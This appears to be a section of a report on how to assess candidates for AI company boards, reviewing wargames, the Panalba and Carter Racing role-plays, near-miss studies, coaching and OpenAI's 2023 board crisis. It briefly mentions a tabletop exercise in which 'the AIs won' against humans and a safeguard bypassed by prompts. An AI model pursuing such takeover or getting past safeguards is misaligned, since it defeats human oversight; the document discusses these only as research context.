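In Two Moonshots, players disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those who believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage were prepared to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This was partly a disagreement about facts, so a marking scale that rewards one side would be testing candidates' opinions about China. It would be fairer to ask candidates what evidence would change their minds about the value of being first.

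### Exercises for AI companies and boards

There is little public evidence about how people who run AI companies behave in these games. Groups from AI companies played 4 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report the results of those four separately or say whether any directors took part. RAND has included industry leaders in its simulations but does not name them. No frontier AI developer seems to have published an account of such an exercise with its board.

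Other exercises give players a business role. In one RAND scenario, they act as business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026). *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research, and recommends that frontier developers have a separate function for AI risk and formal routes for escalating concerns. OpenAI's testers could have used such a route when executives dismissed their emails in 2026, provided it led to someone who was not trying to meet the launch date.

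*No Man's Land*, a game from the American investment firm Lux Capital, has a character whose role is even closer to that of an AI company director. Lucas or Layla Mayfield is the chief executive of the fictional company Awesome.Ai, and players weigh safety research against better technology, and long-term investment against short-term business goals. Mayfield is a manager, though, not a non-executive director.

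In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, published by the US National Association of Corporate Directors, Brown (2026) warns that boards may be rehearsing for the wrong crisis if they treat an AI incident like a cyberattack, because after an AI system causes harm, people will want to know why the company allowed it to act as it did. Brown recommends exercises that test when staff must report a problem to the board, how the responsible committee decides, and whether the company has the documents to explain its decisions.

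These exercises would suit companies that use AI, such as banks and retailers, as well as companies that develop it. They prepare a whole board to respond after an incident, but a director of a frontier AI developer also needs to act on warnings before release. The exercises could still show a nominating committee which current directors ask useful questions, though directors may speak less freely if they know they are being assessed.

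### What a game measures

Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, says the aim of the Day After AGI series is preparedness rather than prediction. Following earlier work by Elizabeth Bartels, Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish four types of policy game: those used to learn how experts think a problem works, to compare decisions under different conditions, to find new options, and to judge players against a standard. A test for directors would have to be the last type. The AI exercises in this section mainly explore problems and options or teach the players, so their organisers didn't need to define good performance before play began.

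Players also act a part, so someone who runs an AI company recklessly in Intelligence Rising may be reckless or may be a careful person portraying how they think such companies behave. The facilitators noticed that American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and that players who were confident in a role were not clearly more accurate. Asking candidates to play themselves, as newly appointed directors, would remove some of this ambiguity.

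Assigned roles can also decide the outcome. In one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the organisers made the US government unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. When the organisers gave those qualities to China instead, the AIs won easily, because China had less computing power and influence to use in getting other countries to agree. These were only two games, but marking down the China player in the second game for losing would be unfair.

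Another difficulty is that a group usually makes the decision. Suppose 12 players differ in the quality of their judgment and have equal influence, and the group's decision is exactly as good as their average judgment. The correlation between the quality of one player's judgment and that of the group's decision would be 0.29, compared with 0.58 in a team of three. Assessors could instead record what each person says, as RAND's notetakers do to some extent. But if the first speaker raises the best objection, the others lose the chance to show that they had thought of it too.

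Facilitators are another source of error. The three people who ran the Intelligence Rising games had also helped design the game, and wrote the study with one other colleague. They differed somewhat in how they decided questions such as whether a government could take over a company or how safe a new system was. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge most of these limitations, and the patterns they report are probably real features of their game. But a candidate for a directorship would have good reason to object if their result depended on who ran the game.

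A player commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an online discussion of these games, makes the same complaint. The player wanted to trust that the game would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the outcome depended on quick rulings by an overworked game master. The player had learned about as much from a 90-minute game as from the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took six hours or more.

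RAND's shorter format makes it easier to repeat a scenario, but its runs were not identical either. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions to sharpen the discussion. The groups also differed greatly. Junior analysts made up 9 of the 12 players in the third session, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. If those two groups had given different advice, nobody could have told whether experience, the changes to the scenario or chance was responsible. The 50 participants discussed the problem together within their sessions, so statistically there were only four groups to compare.

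### Whether experts play differently

If people with relevant experience consistently made better decisions in a game, that would be some evidence that the game measures a useful skill. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) reports an unusually direct test, which compared 38 professionals with an average of 15 years of experience in IT and cybersecurity to an inexperienced group. Both groups played a computer game about investing in three kinds of protection against cyberattacks. Players worked alone, without talking to one another, and could repeat the game as often as they liked in each ten-minute session. The game had a predictable version and a partly random one.

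The researchers analysed 1,479 runs. The professionals did not understand the effects of delays in building up protection any better than the novices did, and both groups made similar mistakes when they could not predict attacks. But the professionals were better at learning, over repeated attempts, to invest before an attack. A test that allowed each player only one attempt might have missed this advantage. Giving director candidates a practice scenario first might also be fairer, because their familiarity with games would then affect the results less.

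Other research also suggests that experts and laypeople differ less than one might expect. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run with both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. The experiments mostly used written questions rather than wargames, and they tested how people react to a change in a scenario, not whether they choose well. Still, the results give some support for trying out a directors' exercise on students before running it with the few available experts.

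In Intelligence Rising, players' backgrounds mainly seemed to affect what they paid attention to. Players with technical training often concentrated on research and new capabilities, while those from policy or business often focused on regulation or markets. This is only the facilitators' impression, but a similar bias could affect a board whose directors all come from one profession.

Judging who played well is harder when a crisis has no correct solution. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes an experiment with 214 national security experts. In its 2026 scenario, many small Chinese vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. Players make two moves, and in the first they also set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, is best. But they gave players three presidential priorities,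 in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid an escalating crisis. Assessors who disagreed about the best move could still use such a list to check whether a player's choices served the priorities. An exercise for directors could use the company's own safety framework in the same way.

### Whether the results would repeat

To find out what causes a decision in a wargame, researchers must run the same game many times and change one thing. The International Crisis War Game comes close to this. Its designers varied whether a group's own nuclear command system was vulnerable to cyberattack, and whether the group had a way to attack the enemy's. In 2023 Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues reported results from 580 players. Fear about their own systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence that they could disable the enemy's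 weapons was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive plans. If the same is true of AI companies, a test should include a false reassurance, such as a safeguard that only seems to work, as well as an alarming result.

*Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) shows how much work repeating an exercise can take. Each of its military experiments consisted of 20 to 30 games of 90 to 150 minutes and took about four weeks, including preparation and training. The researchers randomly assigned the games to several commanders and changed the forces and missions each time. They were testing software that estimated where enemy units were, and could check its estimates against the units' actual positions in the simulation, whereas an AI crisis has no comparable set of correct answers.

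Repeating a game tests only its reliability. None of these studies tested validity by comparing players' decisions with their later conduct in office. Researchers have at least repeated one simple boardroom problem, about a dangerous drug called Panalba, with many different groups.

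## Experiments in which boards decide on a dangerous product

Panalba was an antibiotic sold by the American company Upjohn. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban it because its side effects were sometimes fatal, and Upjohn fought the ban. The researcher J. Scott Armstrong turned Upjohn's decision into a role-play, and almost 2,000 people in ten countries took part between 1972 and 1977. The role-play is probably the closest published experiment to a board under pressure to launch a product, although Panalba was already on sale.

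### The Panalba board

Seven people play Upjohn's directors. They all read that Panalba brings in about $18 million a year, or 12% of the company's American income. It also causes an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, because competing drugs work just as well, cost about the same and have no serious side effects. A panel of impartial scientists has unanimously recommended a ban. Bad publicity is very unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products. The board has 45 minutes to choose one of five options:

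1. Recall Panalba immediately and destroy it.
2. Stop making it, but sell the existing stock.
3. Stop advertising it, but supply doctors who ask for it.
4. Keep marketing it until the ban takes effect.
5. Keep marketing it, and use legal, political and other means to prevent the ban.

Most players were management students, and about a sixth of the groups came from executive training courses. In the ordinary version, players received no instructions about whose interests the directors should serve. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, reported that 79% of the 57 groups playing this version chose the fifth option and none chose the first.

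Armstrong also gave the background to 71 managers, students and academics without assigning them roles, and told them that Upjohn had fought the ban. Of these, 97% called Upjohn's decision socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman. In a later article for company directors, Armstrong concluded that people make different choices when they act than when they only contemplate a decision.

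The outsiders and the directors differed in more than their roles. The outsiders answered a questionnaire about social responsibility, whereas the directors had spent 45 minutes listening to six colleagues. The role sheets were also biased towards the drug. Three of the seven directors started out with a favourable view of it, and the president's sheet listed two ways of stopping the FDA: an injunction from a judge the president knew, and political pressure from above. No sheet included an argument for a recall. Many real boards probably have a similar bias, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from acting as a director and how much from the material.

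### How the instructions changed the decision

In three other versions, Armstrong changed what the players knew about their duties. In one, boards learned that a 1950 resolution committed them to maximising profits for shareholders. In another, the resolution committed them to considering everyone who contributed to the company, including customers and employees. In the last, representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community took four of the seven seats.

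| Version | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose options 2 to 4 | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to everyone affected | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

The boards with a duty to shareholders saw estimates of what each option would cost shareholders. The boards in the last two versions also saw estimates of the losses to customers and employees. Compared with a recall, fighting the ban would save shareholders $16 million and employees $1.8 million but cost customers $33.8 million. Armstrong invented these estimates to make the choice stark.

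The first two rows are nearly identical, so most players seem to have assumed a duty to shareholders unless someone told them otherwise. The third row is more striking because its boards had the same seven roles as those in the first, including the three directors who liked the drug. Boards with representatives recalled the drug somewhat more often than those in the third row, but the overall difference was not statistically significant, and changing the seats had also removed two of the drug's three supporters.

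The 24 groups that received figures for everyone's losses but no statement of duty behaved no more responsibly than groups that saw only the shareholders' losses. Armstrong writes that a statement of duty without the figures also failed, but gives no numbers for this. The need for both matters for AI because OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh the public benefit and the people affected as well as shareholders' returns. On Armstrong's evidence, that duty would have more effect if board papers estimated the harm to outsiders next to the expected revenue.

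The effect is large enough to worry anyone designing a test. If half the groups had no stated duty and the other half played one of the last two versions, the correlation between the version and fighting the ban would be about 0.57. That is roughly twice the correlation between assessment centre results and later job performance. The two figures measure different things, but a paragraph in the instructions could plausibly affect a candidate's decision more than anything about the candidate. At a minimum, every candidate needs the same instructions.

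Armstrong goes further and attributes the decisions to the pressure of the role rather than to differences among individuals. His evidence against individual differences is thin. He found no significant differences by nationality or age. Of the 15 groups of older managers, 73% fought the ban, compared with 81% of the 42 younger groups. With so few groups, he could easily have missed a true gap of even 25 percentage points. He also recorded only one decision per group and did not measure any player's courage or knowledge. Perhaps the 12 ordinary groups that chose a milder option each had one stubborn member.

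### What people said beforehand

Before the role-play, 268 of the players read descriptions of the two duties and said which they would follow as managers. The duty to everyone affected was chosen by 76%, and the duty to shareholders by 21%. Afterwards they rated how they had actually behaved on the same scale, which ran from -2 (entirely for shareholders) to +2 (entirely for everyone). In the groups with no stated duty, the average fell by 0.9 points to -0.4, so by their own ratings these players had, on average, favored shareholders more than they had said they would.

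A hospital experiment that Armstrong cites found a wider gap, and its participants were not role-playing. An unfamiliar doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered an unauthorised medicine, actually a placebo, at twice the dose listed on the box, and 95% of the nurses followed the order. When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 94% said they would refuse.

An interviewer who asks candidates what they would do if a chief executive insisted on a launch may get answers like those of the 33. This is one reason to also watch candidates make decisions.

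### Whether the players were only obliging the teacher

One objection is that role-play shows how people comply with an exercise. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman argued in 1969 that it reveals what people guess they would do, which may not be what they would actually do. In the Panalba sessions, nobody could die, and a teacher had told the players to stay in role. Some defended their decision by saying they were only playing that role. If the objection is right, the 79% measures how students imagine drug company directors behave, and the fall to 22% shows that students did what they thought the changed instructions called for.

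Armstrong had several answers. Before any discussion, he asked 32 players what the exercise was testing, and 90% could not guess that it concerned irresponsibility. Groups he ran himself decided no differently from groups run by others. Players were not especially obedient either, since few of the boards with a duty to everyone recalled the drug. He also reviewed 13 studies that compared role-play with ordinary experiments and found substantially different results in only two. The real Upjohn had also made the same choice as most of his groups.

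These answers make it unlikely that players were deliberately helping Armstrong prove his point, but they may still have been imitating a stereotype of a director. The match with Upjohn is a single case, which Armstrong chose because it was extreme. The nurses' behaviour is better evidence that people do harmful things when a role seems to require it, but the nurses were obeying a doctor, whereas directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive.

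A nominating committee may also want to measure compliance, since a new director joins a board whose members already expect certain behaviour, and some directors will go along with it. But the Panalba exercise can't show whether a person is giving way to colleagues or to the organiser. Thirty-three people ran the exercise on 91 occasions, so the basic result does not depend on one teacher or one class. However, Armstrong designed all the versions and ran about 40% of the groups. A replication by a sceptic, using role sheets that argue equally for both sides, would be more informative than another hundred sessions with the original sheets.

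The original case is also easy to find. Armstrong (2004) published it, with instructions for running it, in *The Panalba Role Playing Case*. A candidate who had read about the results would know which answer the assessors wanted.

### Carter Racing and the missing races

The scientists in the Panalba case agree, so the exercise tests whether directors will act on strong evidence when doing so goes against their company's interests. Carter Racing, a teaching case by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, also requires people to work out what the evidence means. *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), a renamed version, puts the reader in charge of a small motor-racing team, with an hour to decide whether to race.

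The team has finished in the top five in 12 of its 24 races, but its engine has failed in 7. Another top-five finish would probably win a sponsor worth $1 million a year. Another engine failure, on national television, would lose that sponsor and a $500,000 oil contract. Withdrawing would also lose the sponsor and leave the team about $42,500 in debt. The morning is unusually cold, at 40°F (4°C), and the engine mechanic suspects that cold damages a gasket. The chief mechanic argues for racing because "nobody ever won a race sitting in the pits". He disagrees about the cold and supplies a chart in which the seven failures are spread across the temperature range.

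In the second part of Brittain and Sitkin's case, the engine mechanic, when asked, admits to being unsure, since the engine also failed once at 75°F. The mechanic adds that the team now fits the gasket differently and has had no trouble for two races. This is weak reassurance, because at the season's failure rate, two races in a row would pass without trouble about half the time anyway.

Brittain and Sitkin modelled the case on the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched on a cold morning in January 1986 and which broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Before the launch, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The record of earlier flights, as the presidential commission on the accident later set it out, shows where the reasoning goes wrong:

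1. Seals had suffered heat damage on seven flights. Four of these took place at 63°F or below and three at 66°F or above. A chart of the seven alone makes temperature look irrelevant.
2. But the question is how often damage occurs at each temperature. Answering it requires the flights without damage too, and the chart leaves them out.
3. All 17 of those flights took place at 66°F or above. The seals were therefore damaged on 4 of the 4 colder flights and on 3 of the 20 warmer ones.
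4. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 300 times.

In the racing case, the 40°F morning is also 13 degrees colder than any earlier race day, so even the complete record can't give an exact failure rate for that temperature. But the record gives the team no reason to rely on the season's average failure rate of 29%. A board at a frontier AI developer would have the same problem if a report listed the prompts that had got past a safeguard but left out how many people had tried, or which kinds of prompt had never worked.

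### How people decide in the racing case

Business teachers often say that most groups decide to race, but they seldom give counts. The result presumably depends on how much a teacher reveals when students ask for more data.

The best published figures are for people deciding alone. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave a modified version of the case to 290 graduate business students at HEC Paris. The students had all the data, but in two graphs with different scales, one for races with failures and one for races without. Of the 182 who had already played a video game that teaches people to look for evidence against their own beliefs, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of the 108 who had not.

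The students picked their own training dates, so they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The difference remained among students who had trained within a few days before or after the case. It also seemed to last, since students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did not race significantly more often than those who had trained 11 days earlier.

University grades, scores on the business-school admission test and a short test of whether people question their first intuition did not predict which students would race. This gives some support to the view that a good CV is weak evidence of this kind of judgment. But all the students had been admitted to the same selective school, so their scores probably varied too little for a fair test. Students who raced were at most slightly more confident than those who withdrew, so an assessor could not have identified the better decisions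 from how confident students were.

The decision alone is a poor score, because a timid candidate who never looks at the second graph will withdraw and pass. Panalba has the same flaw, since someone who recalls every product would get full marks. Sellier and colleagues also had two people read the students' written reasons and count the arguments for and against racing, and a test for directors would need something similar. The test could also add a second racing case in which the full data show that a frightening pattern means nothing. A candidate who withdraws only from the first race has probably understood the data, while one who withdraws from both is cautious.

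### Managers who were lucky

Assessors can also misjudge a decision because they know how it turned out. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. As Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen later described the scenario in the *Harvard Business Review*, the manager was developing an unmanned spacecraft and, under time pressure, skipped both a review by colleagues and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that the flaw caused a problem and the craft survived only because of how the sun happened to be shining on it, and the rest that the same problem ruined the mission.

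Participants gave the lucky manager about the same ratings as the successful one. Their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different, although all three managers had made the same decisions. People who worked for NASA or its contractors showed the same pattern, so familiarity with space missions did not prevent it.

An outcome can be useful evidence about a manager when the assessor knows nothing else. If careful managers fail 5% of the time, careless ones fail 30% of the time, and the two groups are equally common, a success raises the chance that a manager is careful from 50% to about 58%. But the participants already knew what the manager had done, so the result should have added almost nothing. If anything, the near miss was bad news, because it showed that the flaw was real.

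Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do themselves. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same failure data but gave only some people an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people who knew of near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. A candidate for a directorship could therefore state the right probability of failure and still take too much risk.

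The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw one as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. This comes from the summary of a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Leaders may be able to encourage the second view. Records of problems on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 showed that the agency recognised near misses more readily when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

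Interviews are especially prone to this error because questions about past behaviour usually end by asking what happened. Interviewers could score the candidate's decision and then ask about the outcome, mainly to check the story. An assessor of a written case should never learn how the fictional launch turned out. A nominating committee risks the same error when it is impressed by a candidate's ten years at a company without an accident.

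### Later conduct

None of these researchers followed the participants into their careers. Armstrong could not have linked his results to what individuals did later, because a group's vote doesn't show who argued against it. Sellier and colleagues had each student's own decision, but they compared it with grades and test scores rather than later behavior. No published study seems to test whether a person's choice in Panalba or Carter Racing predicts how they handle a real danger.

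Armstrong had reason to think that role-play can forecast decisions. In an earlier study by Wayman Crow and Robert Noel, people played Mexico's leader in a disguised version of the events before the United States annexed Texas. They chose a response from 1 (peaceful) to 11 (warlike). Historians thought the best choice would have been 1 or 2, but only 1% of the players chose either. Most (57%) chose 4 or 5, as the real leader had, with disastrous results.

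These experiments are evidence of what a typical person does in a given position. A nominating committee needs to know which candidates would do better than the typical person, and an exercise that shows typical behavior well can be useless for that. In the ordinary Panalba case, for example, no group recalled the drug, so a test that passed only those who did would have rejected everyone. The version with representatives on the board, in which 22% fought the ban and 29% recalled the drug, would separate candidates better, but nobody knows whether it would identify the right ones.

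Business schools have taught both cases for decades, and some of their former students must now be directors. A school that had kept students' individual answers could compare them with the same people's later votes on recalls or safety warnings, if their companies agreed to share board minutes. The comparison would need many graduates, because most directors never have to make such a decision.

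## Why a candidate who passes may act differently in office

Candidates know that assessors are watching them, and most people can concentrate and behave well for the few hours a test lasts. Psychologists call how people perform in these conditions maximum performance, and how they perform on ordinary days, when nobody is obviously assessing them, typical performance. A test for directors mostly measures maximum performance, but much of a director's work depends on typical performance.

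### Best and usual performance

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared typical and maximum performance among supermarket cashiers. For typical performance, they used the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of entries the cashier cancelled per shift. For maximum performance, they measured speed and accuracy during several timed periods. The measures correlated "only slightly", according to Cascio and Aguinis (2001) in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, although the same cashiers should have done best on both if they differed only in skill. A later meta-analysis put the average correlation across studies at 0.42. At that level, more than a third of the people in the top half when watched are in the bottom half in ordinary work.

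Sackett and his colleagues attributed the gap to effort. Nearly everyone tries hard when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best and have to keep it up only briefly, so the remaining differences come mainly from ability. Over months of ordinary work, people also differ in how much effort they choose to make.

Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites. The researchers chose a tiring task on purpose, and eight other students gave up early. Students worked harder when they knew they were being evaluated, and their results then depended more on their knowledge and skill and less on their effort.

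An assessor can learn in an afternoon whether a candidate can spot what a safety report leaves out. It is much harder to learn whether the same person will still read reports that closely in their third year on the board. Assessors also reward candidates for raising doubts, whereas a director's colleagues may be hoping that nobody will.

Interviews may predict conduct in office better than exercises do, because they ask about choices. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, studied teamwork among 167 MBA students at a Canadian university. Fellow students rated each person's typical teamwork and their teamwork during a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both, but motivation, which the researchers judged from interview answers about past decisions and future intentions, predicted only typical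 teamwork. In an earlier analysis of the 79 students who gave interviews, both past-behaviour and situational questions predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork.

That is encouraging for interviewers, but these students already had their places on the course, so they had less reason to embellish their answers than someone who wants a seat on a board.

Sackett warned in 2007 that little research had compared typical and maximum performance fairly. Field studies often measured the two in different ways or at different times, which lowers the correlation even if people behave consistently. The figure of 0.42 may therefore exaggerate the gap between typical and maximum performance. Laboratory studies, which may last only an afternoon, can't show how effort changes over years.

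### Guessing what the assessors want

Assessors often don't tell candidates which qualities they are scoring, but some candidates work it out. Researchers measure this skill by asking candidates what they thought the assessors were looking for and comparing the answers with the real list. *Candidates’ ability to identify criteria in nontransparent selection procedures* (König, Melchers and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier studies in which candidates who guessed well tended to get higher scores. König, Melchers and colleagues examined the skill in both an assessment centre and a structured interview.

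This means a candidate could score well on "independence" simply by realising that independence was on the list. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, argue that skill at guessing the criteria may help to explain why such tests predict job performance. People also have to work out what situations demand of them in their jobs, and later research found that good guessers tended to perform better at work. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, assessors who tell everyone the criteria measure each quality more accurately but predict overall job performance less well.

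The argument is convincing for most jobs, because an employee who works out what the manager wants tends to get a good rating. It is less convincing for a non-executive director, who has no manager to please. A director who reads the situation well might notice that a presenter has avoided the board's question, or might sense that everyone in the room wants the launch approved and go along with it. A high score doesn't show how a candidate would use the skill.

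### Coaching, leaks and practice with AI

A coached candidate doesn't need to guess what the assessors want to hear, because someone else has already done so. The evidence on coaching directors is mostly anecdotal. One Dutch institution spent a week preparing each candidate and had never had one rejected. It may have coached well, or it may have nominated good people. No published study seems to have measured how much coaching raises a prospective director's score.

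Some coaching makes a test fairer. A briefing on what the Dutch supervisors expected, for example, might have spared their foreign candidate a second interview. Coaching does more damage when it supplies the answer itself, such as a rehearsed story about standing up to a chief executive.

Test materials are especially likely to leak in a small field. A few search firms and law firms could advise most of the candidates for AI boards, and candidates who have taken the test can describe it to others. Some scenarios are already public, including the Panalba case and its results. A leak probably does the most harm to a case exercise built around a single hidden flaw, because a candidate who knows the flaw no longer has to find it. It does less harm to a role-play, because the candidate still has to respond to another person.

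Leaks also inflate scores, which makes a fixed pass mark unreliable. A scoring error had the same effect on the American armed forces' entrance test. *Measuring Job Competency* (Green and Wigdor, 1991) reports that the forces believed about 5% of their recruits from 1976 to 1980 were in the test's lowest eligible category. The true figure was closer to 30%, and the forces had enlisted 250,000 people who did not meet the standard.

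Candidates can practise cheaply with an AI model. They can ask it to invent an ambiguous test result, play an impatient chief executive and criticise their replies, and can repeat this every evening for a month. There seem to be no published studies of how this affects the selection of directors. Such practice would probably reduce the advantage of candidates who can afford a coach, but make everyone's answers sound more alike. If candidates complete a written exercise at home, assessors may be marking a model's answers instead of the candidates' own judgment.

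Practice can also produce real improvement. The students who played a training game withdrew more often from the motor race afterwards, and since the game was a separate exercise, they had learned something general. A committee could similarly tell learning from memorisation by checking whether a well-prepared candidate also does well on an unfamiliar problem.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

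Even an honest, uncoached candidate may act differently when their job, friendships or money are at stake. OpenAI's board faced such pressure in public. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

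More came out in the spring of 2026, when people on both sides testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Toner said there was no single cause. The directors had objected to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and the process had started when Sutskever confided his worries, Newsday reported. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to CBS News. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things.

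Altman denied this account. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an earlier review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. According to the same summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

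KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the trial did not settle who was right in 2023.

The directors were judging a person rather than a dangerous-capability finding, so the case provides little evidence of how well they judged AI risk. It is better evidence of the pressures that would be hard to reproduce in a test.

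Time is one reason a candidate who passes may act differently in office. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Almost any candidate would object if a case file said that a company had launched a major product without telling its board. A serving director may already have seen several smaller omissions and come to regard them as normal.

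Directors may also have money at stake. In May 2026, Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. It was presumably worth far less in 2023, but the company was then preparing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Money does not obviously explain Sutskever's change of mind, though, since he had voted to dismiss Altman despite his stake, and he also testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI.

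Loyalty and the threat to the company are harder to separate. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, exchanged messages with Altman while he was out. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

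Directors who challenge a chief executive can also lose their seats. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley resigned from the board after Altman's reinstatement. Toner and Sutskever left as well, and only D'Angelo stayed.

Sutskever would probably have done well in a case exercise about a chief executive who misleads the board. He gathered complaints, put them in writing and voted to act. But the exercise would have ended there, without testing how he would respond to the employees' letter. It is also hard to judge whether his reversal was a mistake. If almost all the staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's board would still have had legal control of the company, but with hardly anyone left in it, so backing down may have been the sensible choice by then. A critic could reply that the directors should have foreseen the revolt before they voted.

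Organisers can imitate some of this pressure with hostile role-players and tight time limits. But they can't make candidates risk losing a fortune or friends they have worked with for eight years.

### How many poor candidates a test would catch

Suppose 100 people take a test, 20 of them would perform badly as directors, and a supervisor rejects the 20 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that scores and later conduct both follow a bell curve, and that the test's validity is 0.3, about what assessment centres achieve in ordinary jobs. The calculation has five steps:

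1. If scores had nothing to do with conduct, the supervisor would be rejecting people at random. A fifth of the 20 poor candidates, or 4, would be among those rejected.
2. On a bell curve, the lowest fifth begins 0.84 standard deviations below the average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.) This is the pass mark.
3. The 20 poor candidates are, on average, 1.40 standard deviations below the average in conduct. With a validity of 0.3, they are only 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 below the average on the test, so a typical poor candidate passes.
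4. Their scores vary almost as widely as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. The pass mark is 0.42 below their own average, and about 33% of them score lower than that. A third of 20 is 6.6, or about 7.
5. The other 13 poor candidates pass. Since the supervisor rejects 20 people and only 7 of them are poor, the other 13 would have been acceptable directors.

With a validity of 0.5, the poor candidates average 0.70 below the mean on the test, and about 9 of them fail.

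| Validity | Poor candidates rejected | Poor candidates approved (false passes) | Good candidates rejected (false fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Green and Wigdor use the same kind of model for military recruits and point out that a minimum score on an entrance test does not guarantee a minimum standard of work. They also object to dividing performance into success and failure, because performance varies by degree. In this example, the 20th-worst director would hardly differ from the 21st-worst.

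If researchers measured validity against ordinary job performance, the coefficient already reflects the difference between best and usual performance, so that difference does not add to these errors. Uneven coaching does add to them, because it can change the ranking, whereas raising everyone's score by the same amount would not. If coaching raised one candidate's score by half a standard deviation, it would move someone who was 12th from the bottom to about 25th, so that person would pass and the supervisor would reject somebody else.

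Whether the test is worth using depends on what would happen without it. If the supervisor would otherwise approve all 100 people, a test with a validity of 0.3 prevents 7 bad appointments but also rejects 13 good candidates. That is worthwhile only if a bad appointment does at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a good candidate. With a validity of 0.5, a bad appointment needs to do only about 1.3 times as much harm. A bad director at a frontier AI developer could easily do that much, unless good candidates are so scarce that rejecting one would leave the seat empty.

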